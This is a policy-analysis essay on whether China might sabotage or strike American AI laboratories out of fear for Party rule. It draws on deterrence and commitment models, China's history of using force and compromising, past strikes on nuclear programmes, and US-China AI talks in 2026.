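Fearon returned to the subject in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. He argues that AGI would not cancel the main effect of nuclear weapons, which is to let even a much weaker country destroy an attacker's cities.

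To escape that threat, the country with AGI would need a nearly perfect first strike or a nearly perfect missile defence. The strike would work only if thousands of uncertain steps went right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. The defender could add decoys, move weapons at random and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop a bomb smuggled into a port.

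Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more may win even if it is weaker. North Korea has a tiny economy, but Kim Jong Un plausibly cares more about keeping power than China, South Korea or the United States cares about removing him.

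The Party's doctrine would help it in such an auction. A government that publicly puts its own rule above everything else would be a determined bidder in any crisis over that rule, and a foreign government that believed the doctrine would hesitate to threaten it. An American attempt to remove the Party by force would be extremely dangerous even if the United States had much better AI. China's leaders therefore run less risk by waiting, which weakens the case for preventive action.

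Fearon accepts that AI could still affect limited wars. Better targeting might, for example, help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. If the United States had the better targeting instead, China would expect a lower chance of winning such a war. The Party would then face the ordinary military pressure to act early, and the risk that defeat would damage its authority would add to that pressure.

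Fearon worries more about subversion, which nuclear weapons can't protect against. He expects AGI to help individuals and small groups, as well as states, spread distrust and weaken governments. But he considers it fanciful that anyone could use AGI to make huge majorities believe whatever its owner wanted. An attack on any one laboratory would not stop the subversion he expects.

Leaders will find his argument reassuring only if they accept it. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe AI can do. Chinese military writers have overestimated American AI before.

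### Promising restraint

Mueller groups the ways a government can avert an attack on an AGI project into three types: making the attack unlikely to succeed, threatening to retaliate, and reassuring and rewarding the potential attacker. Threats of retaliation work badly against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish. Reassurance addresses the commitment problem most directly because it tries to make the rising state's promises believable. Michael Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026) also prefers reassurance to threats of preventive war and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

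Patell and Guest offer the most detailed plan for restraint. They use "trampling" to mean the United States using a decisive AI advantage to threaten another country's survival. Under their plan, Washington would choose not to do this even if it easily could. They present this restraint as a way to protect Americans from a preventive war, and point out that during the Cold War the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability instead of victory.

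One of the two problems they identify is the power-shift problem, which is that a promise made today has to bind a much stronger country later. Washington now cares about its reputation, trade and allies, but it might care much less if it dominated the world. Even a huge financial penalty for breaking its promise could look trivial after years of AI-driven growth.

The type-shift problem is that intentions change. A president who means to respect China's sovereignty may lose the next election or change his mind, and overwhelming power may be tempting. In Patell and Guest's model, China holds back only if the probability that a restrained United States turns aggressive is no higher than China's loss from a preventive conflict divided by its loss from being trampled. If China would lose 0.2 from the conflict and 1 from being trampled, it could tolerate a probability of up to 20%.

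The formula can also include fear for the regime. If trampling would also remove the Party from power, doubling its leaders' loss from 1 to 2, the highest probability of trampling they would tolerate would fall from 20% to 10%. If the conflict also endangered their rule, doubling the loss from fighting to 0.4, the limit would return to 20%. As in the simpler model, fear for the regime makes an attack more attractive only if waiting seems more dangerous to the rulers than fighting.

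Governments can try to make a promise believable by attaching a cost to it. Patell and Guest consider four kinds.

| Kind of cost | What Washington would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tying its hands | Make a public promise that would be embarrassing to break | Voters may not punish a broken promise to a rival, and a dominant country may not fear embarrassment |
| Sunk cost | Pay a price now, whatever it does later | An aggressive government would pay too, since it has even more to gain from avoiding a preventive war |
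| Instalment cost | Take on a price that it must pay later, whatever it does | An aggressive government would accept this as well |
| Reducible cost | Pay now and recover the money by keeping the promise | The gains from breaking the promise might exceed any deposit |

Their nearer-term proposals include regular diplomacy, appointing officials with a record of restraint, more oversight of secret weapons programmes, and a stronger role for Congress in decisions to use force. They also suggest writing respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers describe how their systems should behave. Several of these measures together might be enough, though no single one would be. The measures could also backfire, because Beijing might take new rules for AI weapons as a sign that such weapons were coming.

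More speculative measures would give China something closer to a guarantee. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country, which could seize or destroy them if Washington broke its word. It could also build weapons that fire only after an enemy attack, or systems that automatically disable important American assets if the United States strikes first. Patell and Guest think Washington is very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty today.

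The United States could also try to ensure that its AI systems were unable or unwilling to help with trampling. Beijing would then need to know what every powerful American model could do, that no secret models existed, and that permitted models had not helped to build forbidden ones or to invent weapons that could work without AI.

Patell and Guest are more hopeful if Chinese leaders already doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that it would use one to destroy them. A modest increase in trust might then be enough to prevent an attack. The promise also only has to last until China catches up or the balance otherwise changes, which makes it much easier to believe than a permanent one.

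### Society, companies and the limits of a promise

Most of these measures concern war, but the Party also fears losing power without a war. Patell and Guest define trampling as a threat to a country's survival, so a promise not to trample China could leave out the Party. Anthropic's reassurance to the Chinese people also left it out.

Washington could partly address the Party's political fear. US law defines covert action to include secret government efforts to influence political conditions abroad, which is close to what the Party means by subversion. Patell and Guest suggest closing the loopholes that let a president delay telling Congress about such operations. Telling Congress sooner might not stop an operation, though, because its members might support it. A promise not to try to overthrow the Party would address the fear more directly, but Beijing would struggle to check whether Washington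 was secretly breaking it.

Private companies are harder to cover. The US government can restrict what they sell, as it does with chips, and can demand better security for dangerous models. It has much less power over what a chatbot says about Chinese politics, because the Constitution protects free speech. Restrictions might not reassure Beijing anyway. Chinese officials complain about both China's exclusion from American technology and that technology's political influence, so a ban on offering American models to Chinese users could address the complaint about influence but strengthen the one about exclusion.

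A government cannot promise that its society won't serve as an example to people elsewhere. If AI made America richer, people would compare it with China even if Washington stopped publicizing the comparison. No president would promise to limit the country's wealth to prevent this.

However, an attack would not remove America's example either, because the United States would still be a rich democracy after losing a data centre. In the model, any danger that continues after an attack belongs in both rw and rf, so it cancels out. Suppose that 0.06 of the 0.10 risk of waiting comes from America's example and from AI tools that are already widespread. The rulers would still face that 0.06 if they went to war, so with L at 1 and the original military numbers, they would fight only if the war itself added less than 0.015. They would worry about being unable to get a promise about American society,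 but that would not give them a reason to attack.

Laboratories are the exception, because an attack on them might delay a particular system that Washington could not or would not restrain. The case for preventive action would be strongest if that system were far ahead of anything in China and could break into the networks on which Party rule depends. Reassurance could still help if it dealt with how the system is used. The two governments could agree on security standards, limits to the most dangerous kinds of access, and warnings to each other after an accident or theft. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a game-theoretic study for RAND, finds that shared risks such as misuse and loss of control could create conditions for cooperation. Such an agreement would not require Washington to endorse the Party's rule or Beijing to trust American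 intentions towards it.

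## What history shows about regime fear and the use of force

Rulers who fear losing power may think that a war would save their rule or end it. The formal model cannot show which belief is more common, but China's history offers a partial test, because its Communist leaders have several times feared for their rule and several times used force abroad. The Wire's *How China Chooses War*, an article about a book by the former Indian diplomat Vijay Gokhale, counts five Chinese wars in the three decades after 1949 and no major one since.

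### Force when China's position was getting worse

Christensen (2006), in *Windows and War*, argued that Beijing has tended to use force, even against much stronger opponents, when it feared that its strategic position was worsening rather than when it felt confident about the future. For example, a hostile army might be moving closer to China, or a disputed island might be about to gain a powerful protector. Beckley and Brands (2021), in *What Will Drive China to War?*, report that most scholars who study the question reach a similar conclusion. However, the theory rests on a handful of wars, and worsening trends are easy to find once a war has started.

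Fravel (2008), in *Power Shifts and Escalation*, tested a narrower version on all 23 of China's territorial disputes between 1949 and 2005. He counted occupations of territory, blockades, raids, clashes and wars, and left out most incidents involving less than a battalion or its naval equivalent. By this measure, China used force 16 times, in six of the disputes, and seized less than 3% of the land it contested. It mostly used force when an opponent was taking more of the disputed land or strengthening its forces nearby.

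The shelling of Jinmen in 1954 shows the pattern. Jinmen is an island just off the Chinese coast, held by the rival government on Taiwan. That summer, American and Taiwanese officials were discussing a defence treaty, which Chinese leaders feared would make the division of China permanent. Mao told the Politburo to find ways to "destroy the possibility" of a treaty, and the artillery opened fire in September. This attempt to prevent the treaty failed, and the United States and Taiwan signed it in December.

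In Fravel's account, trouble at home makes a decline look worse to leaders, because they assume the opponent is taking advantage of their weakness, but it does not give them a separate reason to fight. In March 1969, near the end of the most violent phase of the Cultural Revolution, Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao Island. Moscow had doubled its infantry divisions in the region, and Beijing thought Moscow wanted to exploit the chaos in China. China attacked even though it was much weaker and risked nuclear war, so weakness does not guarantee restraint.

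The theory does not explain China's attacks on Vietnamese-held hilltops in the early 1980s, and there is too little evidence to tell whether it explains China's seizure of Mischief Reef in 1994. Fravel left out the 1979 invasion of Vietnam because it was not fought over territory. Many of his sources are Chinese official histories and memoirs, whose writers had reasons to present each Chinese attack as a response to an attack by another country.

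In three other crises, a limited American promise about a particular act seems to have been enough to prevent fighting, even though Beijing distrusted the United States. In 1962 Chiang Kai-shek, Taiwan's leader, prepared to invade the mainland while it was recovering from famine, and China moved five divisions to the coast. Tension eased after an American ambassador told his Chinese counterpart that Washington had no intention of supporting an attack. In 1999 and 2002 Taiwan's presidents made statements that Beijing took as steps towards independence, and Washington again made clear that it did not support them.

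Christensen's theory concerns China's overall strategic position, while Fravel's concerns its hold on particular pieces of land. An American lead in AI would change the strategic balance, so Christensen's theory gives more cause for alarm. But China has fought all its wars at or near its own borders. If American AI made China's prospects over Taiwan look worse every year, this record suggests that China would be more likely to bring forward an attack on Taiwan than to raid a laboratory in California.

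China has also become more inclined to use pressure short of war. Fravel (2016) found that China escalated its dispute with Japan over the Senkaku (Diaoyu) Islands in 2010 and 2012 after Japanese actions challenged its weak position, but the two countries did not fight. According to Zhang (2019), China has mostly used non-military coercion in the South China Sea since 2007, even though its navy has become much stronger.

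Analysts disagree about whether China now faces a closing window. The answer matters because leaders who expect their country to keep rising have less reason to risk war. FPRI's *China's Closing Window* (2025) warns that shrinking options could tempt Beijing to gamble that a crisis or even a war would preserve the regime's legitimacy, although it says deterrence can prevent this. China Leadership Monitor's *Organizing American Policy Around “Peak China” is a Bad Bet* acknowledges that export controls and other obstacles are making China's rise harder, but argues against basing American policy on the idea that China has peaked.

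### China's entry into the Korean War

China's entry into the Korean War is the best Chinese example of a frightened regime choosing war. *The United States and the Causes of War* (Ellis, 2026) describes the conflict as a civil war that quickly became international. After North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, President Harry Truman sent the US Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait, protecting a government that still claimed to rule all of China. In October, when the Party had been in power for one year, an American-led force entered North Korea and advanced towards the Chinese border.

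Premier Zhou Enlai warned through the Indian ambassador that China would intervene if American troops crossed into North Korea. Washington discounted the warning, and Chinese troops began crossing the border on 19 October 1950.

Historians disagree about how far domestic aims drove the decision. Allen Whiting, whose 1960 book *China Crosses the Yalu* relied largely on public Chinese statements, saw it as mainly a defensive response to a hostile army and to the failure of China's warnings. Chen Jian, who could use Chinese documents that appeared decades later, accepted that Mao wanted to protect the border but gave much more weight to his ambitions to keep the revolution moving at home and restore China's standing in the world.

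The timing gives Chen some support. Beijing began gathering a large army in the north-east in July, when the Americans were still losing in the far south of Korea. But a cautious government might have done the same in case the war turned. The Party later used the war to rally the population and to justify a campaign of terror in which, by its own count, it executed about 700,000 "counter-revolutionaries". The war therefore helped the Party tighten its control, but this doesn't prove the Party entered the war for that purpose.

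An American victory in the Korean War might have encouraged the Party's enemies, but Mao's messages to Stalin at the start of October 1950 show that fear for the regime also gave him a reason to stay out. In one draft, he promised troops but warned that a long war could turn businessmen and other Chinese people against the government. In the message that reached Moscow, he declined to send troops for the time being, partly because people were exhausted by years of fighting and wanted peace. He changed his mind within days.

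Korea is also a poor match for an AI lead, because China faced an army already advancing on its border. Its decision to fight was therefore closer to pre-emption than to prevention. NDU Press (2013), a study for the US National Defense University, found that China's uses of force in 1950, 1962, 1969 and 1979 all followed warnings that had failed to deter its opponents. The 2025 white paper and Chen Yixin's articles contain no such warning about American laboratories, but this does not rule out sabotage, which would come without warning.

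### Trouble at home and compromise abroad

By contrast, an earlier study of the same 23 territorial disputes, Fravel's *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* (2005), found that China's leaders had usually compromised when they felt insecure at home. Fravel compared the timing of China's offers of concessions with periods of internal danger, and used Party histories, memoirs and other Chinese sources to trace the leaders' reasoning.

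His totals are easy to misread because the number 17 appears twice. China settled 17 disputes and offered a compromise in 17, but the two groups differ slightly:

- In 15 disputes, China offered a compromise and reached a settlement.
- In the disputes with India and Bhutan, it offered a compromise but had not reached a final settlement by 2005.
- It recovered Hong Kong and Macao without compromising over territory.
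- It did neither over Taiwan and three groups of offshore islands.

Most of the compromises followed one of four internal crises.

| Internal danger | Neighbours to which China offered concessions | What China received or offered to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Revolt in Tibet, 1959 | Burma, Nepal, India | 18% of the land disputed with Burma and 6% with Nepal; it offered to accept 26% from India |
| Famine after the Great Leap Forward and unrest in Xinjiang, early 1960s | North Korea, Mongolia, Pakistan, Afghanistan, the Soviet Union | 29% from Mongolia, 60% from Pakistan and none of the land disputed with Afghanistan |
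| Tiananmen protests, 1989 | The Soviet Union, Laos, Vietnam | About half in each case |
| Separatist violence in Xinjiang, 1990s | Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan | 22% from Kazakhstan, 32% from Kyrgyzstan and 4% of the Pamir mountains disputed with Tajikistan |

In return, Nepal let Chinese troops carry out limited operations against Tibetan rebels on Nepalese soil, and Kazakhstan sent back suspected separatists. Fravel calls the result a "diversionary peace", a play on the theory of diversionary war, in which unpopular leaders start a foreign conflict to unite the public behind them. He also cites statistical research on many countries that found politically insecure leaders were less likely than secure ones to start an international crisis.

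The closest Chinese precedent for a foreign lead in AI is the years after Tiananmen, when China's leaders faced both a threat to their rule and a large foreign military lead. The Party had just shot demonstrators in Beijing, communist governments were falling across Europe, and the Gulf War soon showed how far China's army was behind America's. Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader, told his colleagues to stay calm, keep a low profile and build up the country, and they chose to wait. But they also wanted Western investment and technology, which export controls now make harder to obtain.

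Fravel acknowledges that internal danger does not explain three of the compromises: an offer to Burma in 1956, the transfer of an island to North Vietnam in 1957 and a division of river islands with Russia in 2004. China made no compromises during the early Cultural Revolution, which he attributes to Mao having created the chaos deliberately. Rivalry with the Soviet Union could also explain the 1962 deals, but Fravel argues that Beijing had refused talks with several of the same neighbours during earlier tensions with Moscow, and that it negotiated with Moscow too.

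The larger difficulty is that most of these neighbours were weak and could help China with a specific problem. China conceded a mountain pass to Nepal without looking afraid of it. But it offered no territorial compromise over Taiwan, which its leaders connect with the Party's right to rule. China might compromise over an American AI lead, as it did with these neighbours, or refuse to, as it did over Taiwan, depending on whether Washington had anything to trade that would make the Party safer.

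Both of Fravel's patterns appeared in 1962. China was recovering from a famine that had killed 20 to 30 million people, tens of thousands of Kazakhs had fled Xinjiang, and Chiang was preparing to invade. The Party made generous border offers to North Korea, Mongolia and Pakistan. Its fear was much the same when it dealt with India, but India was behaving differently. India was setting up dozens of military posts on disputed land and would not agree to talks on China's terms, and China attacked it in October.

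A rough comparison of the two studies gives little sign that internal trouble makes force more or less likely overall. If the troubled periods were 1959–62, 1966–69 and 1989–99, they make up a third of the years from 1949 to 2005, and six of the 16 uses of force began in them, about as many as would be expected by chance. The numbers are small, and the choice of periods is debatable, since the Party was hardly secure in 1950 either.

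### Which kind of dictatorship China is

Schweller's *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) offers a simpler reason to expect preventive action from Beijing. Schweller compared how leading powers reacted to rising challengers and found that declining authoritarian powers preferred preventive war, while no democracy had ever started one. Democracies instead accommodated the challenger, formed defensive alliances or built up their own forces.

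Later events and looser definitions weaken this finding. Some scholars count Israel's 1956 attack on Egypt as preventive, and the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 was in effect preventive too. Schweller was writing about dominant powers threatened by a challenger of similar strength, so neither case strictly refutes his theory. But for the same reason, the theory has little bearing on China, which is not the dominant power. The theory also treats all authoritarian governments as one group.

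In *Strongmen and Straw Men*, Weeks (2012) studied which states started military disputes with which others between 1946 and 1999. She sorted dictatorships by whether officers or civilians dominated the government and whether anyone could restrain the leader.

| | Mainly civilian | Mainly military |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues can punish or remove the leader | "Machine", such as the Soviet Union after Stalin: about as cautious as a democracy | "Junta", such as Argentina in 1982: more likely to start disputes |
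| Nobody can restrain the leader | "Boss", such as Stalin: more likely to start disputes | "Strongman", such as Idi Amin of Uganda: more likely to start disputes |

In a machine regime, senior officials can remove a leader who starts a foolish war, and civilian officials tend to be more sceptical of force than soldiers. A boss faces no officials who can remove him. The ruthlessness that helped him take power may make him readier to fight, and his subordinates may be afraid to tell him a plan is bad.

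Other research broadly agrees about one-party states. *The Conflict Behavior of Authoritarian Regimes* (Peceny and Butler, 2004) reports earlier findings that single-party governments are somewhat more peaceful than other dictatorships and that personal dictatorships are more prone to conflict. The relationship between democracy and conflict is less straightforward. Baliga, Lucca and Sjöström examined conflicts from 1816 to 2000 and found that limited democracies were more aggressive than dictatorships.

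Weeks measured personal rule using specialists' answers to questions such as whether high office depended on the leader's favour, whether the ruling committee was a rubber stamp and whether the leader personally controlled the security forces. China under Hu Jintao was close to Weeks's "machine" type, but Xi has since moved it towards the "boss" type. He ended the presidency's two-term limit in 2018, filled the Politburo Standing Committee with allies in 2022, and expelled a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission from the Party in 2025. China Leadership Monitor notes that Qin Gang, Xi's own choice as foreign minister, lost the post after seven months.

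China's classification is still uncertain. *Checks and Balances*, a course chapter that uses Weeks's data, cites present-day China as an example of an autocracy with several centres of power. China has a large civilian party with its own committees and rules, and the government sometimes changes course, as it did in 2022 when it abandoned its Covid-19 restrictions. Outsiders cannot tell whether the Politburo could still remove Xi, and its members may not know either. The purges do not settle the question, since Xi could have ordered them either because nobody can challenge him or because he fears a challenge.

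If China is still a machine regime, Xi's colleagues could punish him for a failed attack on an American laboratory. They could also insist on hearing from the army, the economic planners and the Ministry of State Security. If China has become a boss regime, the decision depends much more on Xi's fears and on what his officials dare to tell him. A personal ruler might also accept more risk because he expects to survive a defeat, as Saddam Hussein did in 1991.

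Weeks's results are averages, and her "disputes" include threats and shows of force as well as wars. Very few resemble an attack on a nuclear-armed superpower. Even bosses are usually careful with such opponents. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, but he did not shoot down the aircraft supplying it.

### Strikes on nuclear programmes

Attacks on nuclear programmes are the closest technological parallel, because the attacker fears what a rival can do once a project succeeds. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons.

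In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Their statistical analysis found a higher risk when the two states had previously fought each other, when the country seeking the bomb was highly autocratic, and when the two states had opposed foreign policies. They found no sign that fear of military retaliation or international condemnation had prevented attacks.

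The estimated effect of earlier violence was large but imprecise, with a coefficient of 2.845 and a standard error of 1.006 (a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9 to 4.8). Fox and colleagues reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's data and code in 2020 and got the same coefficient. This confirms the calculation but doesn't test the choice of cases, which matters because governments with open archives are more likely to reveal that they considered an attack.

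China and the United States have opposed policies and fought each other in Korea, so two of the three conditions apply. The third does not, because the country ahead in AI is a democracy. The finding about retaliation is also less worrying here, because the targets in Fuhrmann and Kreps's data did not have nuclear weapons and the United States has thousands. Attacks on nuclear programs also have little to do with fear of losing power at home. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and joined the United States in bombing Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. Both attackers were democracies that feared their targets would build nuclear weapons.

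The United States considered such an attack on China in 1963. The Kennedy administration feared that a Chinese bomb would make Mao more aggressive, and American planners listed options that included sabotage, air strikes and an invasion by Taiwan's forces. That July, Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

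The following year a State Department study argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power much. It also argued that a strike would only delay the program, because China could rebuild and the Americans might miss important sites. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers recommended against an unprovoked attack, preferring to let China test its bomb. They left open acting jointly with Moscow or during a wider war. Johnson was also campaigning for election as the candidate less likely to start a war. China tested the bomb on 16 October.

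American officials knew less about China's nuclear programme than they thought. In August their intelligence agencies judged that a test was unlikely before the end of the year. The agencies also expected the first bomb to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium, from a part of the programme they had misjudged. An attack on plutonium production might have started a war without stopping the test.

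The Soviet Union came closer to attacking China's nuclear facilities, or at least wanted others to think so. In August 1969, five months after the ambush on Zhenbao Island, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if Moscow destroyed them. The Soviets dropped similar hints to other governments. China's leaders took the danger seriously enough to leave Beijing that October.

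Moscow's reasons for holding back are less clear than Washington's, because many of the relevant Soviet records remain closed. Moscow may have been bluffing. An attack could have led to a long war against a country with about 800 million people and a few nuclear weapons. Washington had also signalled its disapproval, and Beijing gave Moscow part of what it wanted by agreeing to border talks. The threat also helped push Mao towards the United States, which Moscow did not want.

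Washington and Moscow contemplated strikes because they worried about Chinese weapons and behaviour, not because they feared for their own hold on power. Both decided they could live with a nuclear-armed China. The Soviet Union, China's communist neighbour, made the more serious threat, even though it was ideologically much closer to Beijing than the United States was. These cases are therefore better evidence of how governments respond to a foreign advance they see as a military threat than of how they respond to one they see as a threat to their rule.

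### How Moscow dealt with foreign radio

Western radio threatened the Soviet Communist Party's control but could do no military damage. The Voice of America, the BBC and Radio Liberty broadcast in Russian to the Soviet Union, and Radio Liberty in particular gave listeners news about their own country that Soviet censors had removed. Soviet leaders treated the stations as a serious danger for four decades.

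Soviet leaders responded to Western radio broadcasts mainly by jamming them, which means broadcasting noise on the same frequency. Jamming began in 1948 and came to use a huge network of transmitters. Moscow eased it when relations with the West improved and increased it when unrest threatened. It stopped jamming most BBC and Voice of America broadcasts in 1963, resumed in August 1968 as Soviet troops entered Czechoslovakia, stopped again in 1973, and resumed in 1980 during the strikes in Poland. It jammed Radio Liberty without a break until 1988.

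Jamming was expensive and incomplete. It worked best in the centres of large cities, and many people listened in the countryside instead. The Soviet government accepted those limits and did not threaten war over the broadcasts. It probably saw that bombing a transmitter in West Germany would risk a nuclear exchange, and that the Americans could soon replace the station.

The response to foreign broadcasts was sometimes violent. In 1978 an assassin in London killed Georgi Markov, a Bulgarian exile who broadcast for the BBC and Radio Free Europe, Radio Liberty's sister station. Investigators and historians generally blame the Bulgarian secret service, with Soviet help. In 1981 a bomb injured several people at the two stations' headquarters in Munich. Later evidence linked the attack to Romania's government. The stations stayed on the air. These are small-scale precedents for covert violence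 against a foreign source of ideas, and they are more relevant to sabotage than any of China's wars.

Jamming resembles China's blocking of foreign websites and chatbots. Such blocking can keep out ideas but not hackers, so the radio precedent applies much better to persuasion than to cyberattacks.

### How far the cases apply to AI

A nuclear programme needs large specialised plants and has a recognisable milestone, the first test, yet American intelligence still made serious mistakes about China's programme. AI has no equivalent test, and a laboratory can make its most important advance inside ordinary data centres and keep the result private. Beijing might therefore miss the moment when acting would have mattered, or mistake an ordinary product release for it.

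China's leaders may keep waiting for better evidence because it is hard to know when their chance to act is ending. But the Party has a habit of acting early on weak evidence, so it could treat a rumour of a breakthrough as its last warning. China's leaders have reacted most forcefully to things they could see, such as troops, outposts and treaties. A secret model gives them much less to react to, though a public American announcement of a decisive system might provoke a similar reaction.

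Another difference is that private companies are developing frontier AI. Washington could calm the 1962 crisis by refusing to support Chiang, who could not invade without American help. It has less control over AI companies than it had over Chiang, and an attack on one company would not stop the others.

Almost all the states that attacked or nearly attacked a nuclear programme were at least as strong as the target and did not risk nuclear retaliation from it. China would be attacking a stronger country that could destroy it. Beijing accepted such a risk when it ambushed Soviet troops in 1969, but that was over a small island on its own border, where it could limit the fighting. No government is known to have attacked a technology project inside a stronger nuclear-armed state out of fear for its own rule.

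## The choices open to Beijing and their chances of success

The last of the five premises is that preventive action could work better than the alternatives. Even a frightened government has little reason to attack a laboratory if it can make itself safer by less drastic means. The table gives rough judgements of Beijing's main options, assuming the American lead has grown well beyond today's.

| Choice | Fear it answers | Cost | Chance of working | Risk to Party rule |
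|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tighter control of information | Persuasion and help for protesters | Slower growth; less honest information for officials | Good against foreign services, poor against agents posing as Chinese users | Low if gradual |
| Catching up | Nearly all of them | Enormous spending | Good if the gap is months, poor if it widens quickly | Low |
| Releasing open-weight models | Exclusion by an American monopoly | Lost revenue; rivals can study the models | Good while Chinese models are close to the best | Low to moderate |
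| Diplomacy | Accidents, misunderstandings, exclusion | Some limits on China's own AI | Fair for narrow agreements | Very low |
| Mineral export controls | Exclusion from chips | Lost sales; new foreign suppliers | Good for a short-term bargain | Low |
| Theft of technology | Falling behind; ignorance of secret models | Sanctions; tighter American security | Fair | Low |
| Pressure on Taiwan | Military decline | From lost trade to a major war | Poor against a lead that already exists | Low for exercises, very high for war |
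| Covert sabotage | One dangerous system | Retaliation if discovered | Fair for a short delay, poor for a long one | Moderate to high |
| Open strikes | One dangerous system | War with a nuclear-armed state | Poor | Extreme |

### Control at home and catching up

The Party could tighten its control of information almost at once, because it already has the filters, the content rules for AI and the power to close Chinese companies. This would limit the influence of American AI on public opinion without provoking a war. But it would not protect China's submarines from an American system that could find them, and it would do little to stop one that could break into police networks from abroad.

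Restricting online services can also endanger a government that does it clumsily. On 4 September 2025 Nepal blocked 26 social media platforms. Mass protests broke out four days later, police killed at least 19 people, and the prime minister resigned the next day. The protesters were also angry about corruption, and Nepal had no replacements for the services it had blocked. China has its own versions of nearly everything it blocks, so banning one more American chatbot would cause little trouble. Severe restrictions on the Chinese AI products that hundreds of millions of people use would be riskier.

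Catching up would address more of Beijing's fears than any other choice, because better Chinese AI would improve censorship, cyber defence and weapons. A shortage of talent is probably not the main obstacle. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, an American think-tank, found in 2025 that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's papers had studied and worked only in China.

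Chips are a bigger problem. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, cites US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the best chip China could buy under licence in November was the H200, a second-tier product of the American company Nvidia. Chinese companies were ordering few of them while developing their own, which he thought were "probably many years behind".

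Bessent has an interest in presenting American controls as effective. If he is right about the orders, though, they suggest that Beijing is patient, because a country that expected the next two years to settle the world's balance of power would probably buy every good chip it could get. Chinese companies' ability to rent better chips in data centres abroad may be part of the explanation. The US Commerce Department moved to restrict such rentals on 16 November.

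AI Plus could still succeed without the best chips, unless American systems start improving much faster than China can follow. Catching up also makes Beijing less tempted to attack. Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia cannot otherwise compete.

### Giving models away

Publishing the weights of Chinese models weakens any American monopoly. Once a capable model is public, an American company can no longer decide who has that capability, and other governments have less reason to accept American terms for access. This addresses Li Yan's complaint about an "exclusive AI club".

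The policy of releasing models openly works only while Chinese models are nearly as good as American ones, because China cannot give away a capability it does not have. It also reduces the Party's control, because someone abroad can offer Chinese readers an uncensored copy of a Chinese model. American laboratories and armed forces can study the models too. The Party's tolerance of these risks suggests that officials highly value growth and escaping dependence, and that they do not fear ideas above everything else.

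### A club of China's own

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is a diplomatic answer to the fear of exclusion. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding treaty in July 2026, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) names Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founders. WAICO is based in Shanghai, and its official aim is to make AI beneficial, safe and fair.

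Xi presented WAICO as a response to the wishes of poorer countries. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed it and told the conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Support from poorer countries could help China shape technical standards and find customers for its models.

WAICO can do much less about an American lead. Apart from China, none of the founders that Xinhua names has an AI lab near the frontier, and a treaty cannot bind a country that has not joined it. Washington is unlikely to accept rules from WAICO. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

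### What the two presidents agreed in 2026

Talks with Washington matter more, because the US government has the most power over the leading laboratories. Xi and Trump met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. The instruction to set up a channel for talks came in May. The most definite result came in September, when the two governments agreed to establish a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but cited analysts who thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

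The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026).

China's acceptance of the term "super intelligence" in the dialogue's name is poor evidence that Beijing expects machines far more capable than people, or expects their first owner to rule the world. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, the presidents agreed to use the term. The Trump administration prefers it as a name for AI in general.

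Shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that the two countries would share methods for testing AI and create a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, for example, a quick warning might persuade Beijing that it was not under attack. But two days before the presidents met, public statements had not explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

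After Shenzhen, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Xi and President Joe Biden had made a narrower agreement in 2024 that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new promise covers more, but neither government gives up much by making it, since neither wants a machine to start a war. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the promise would work.

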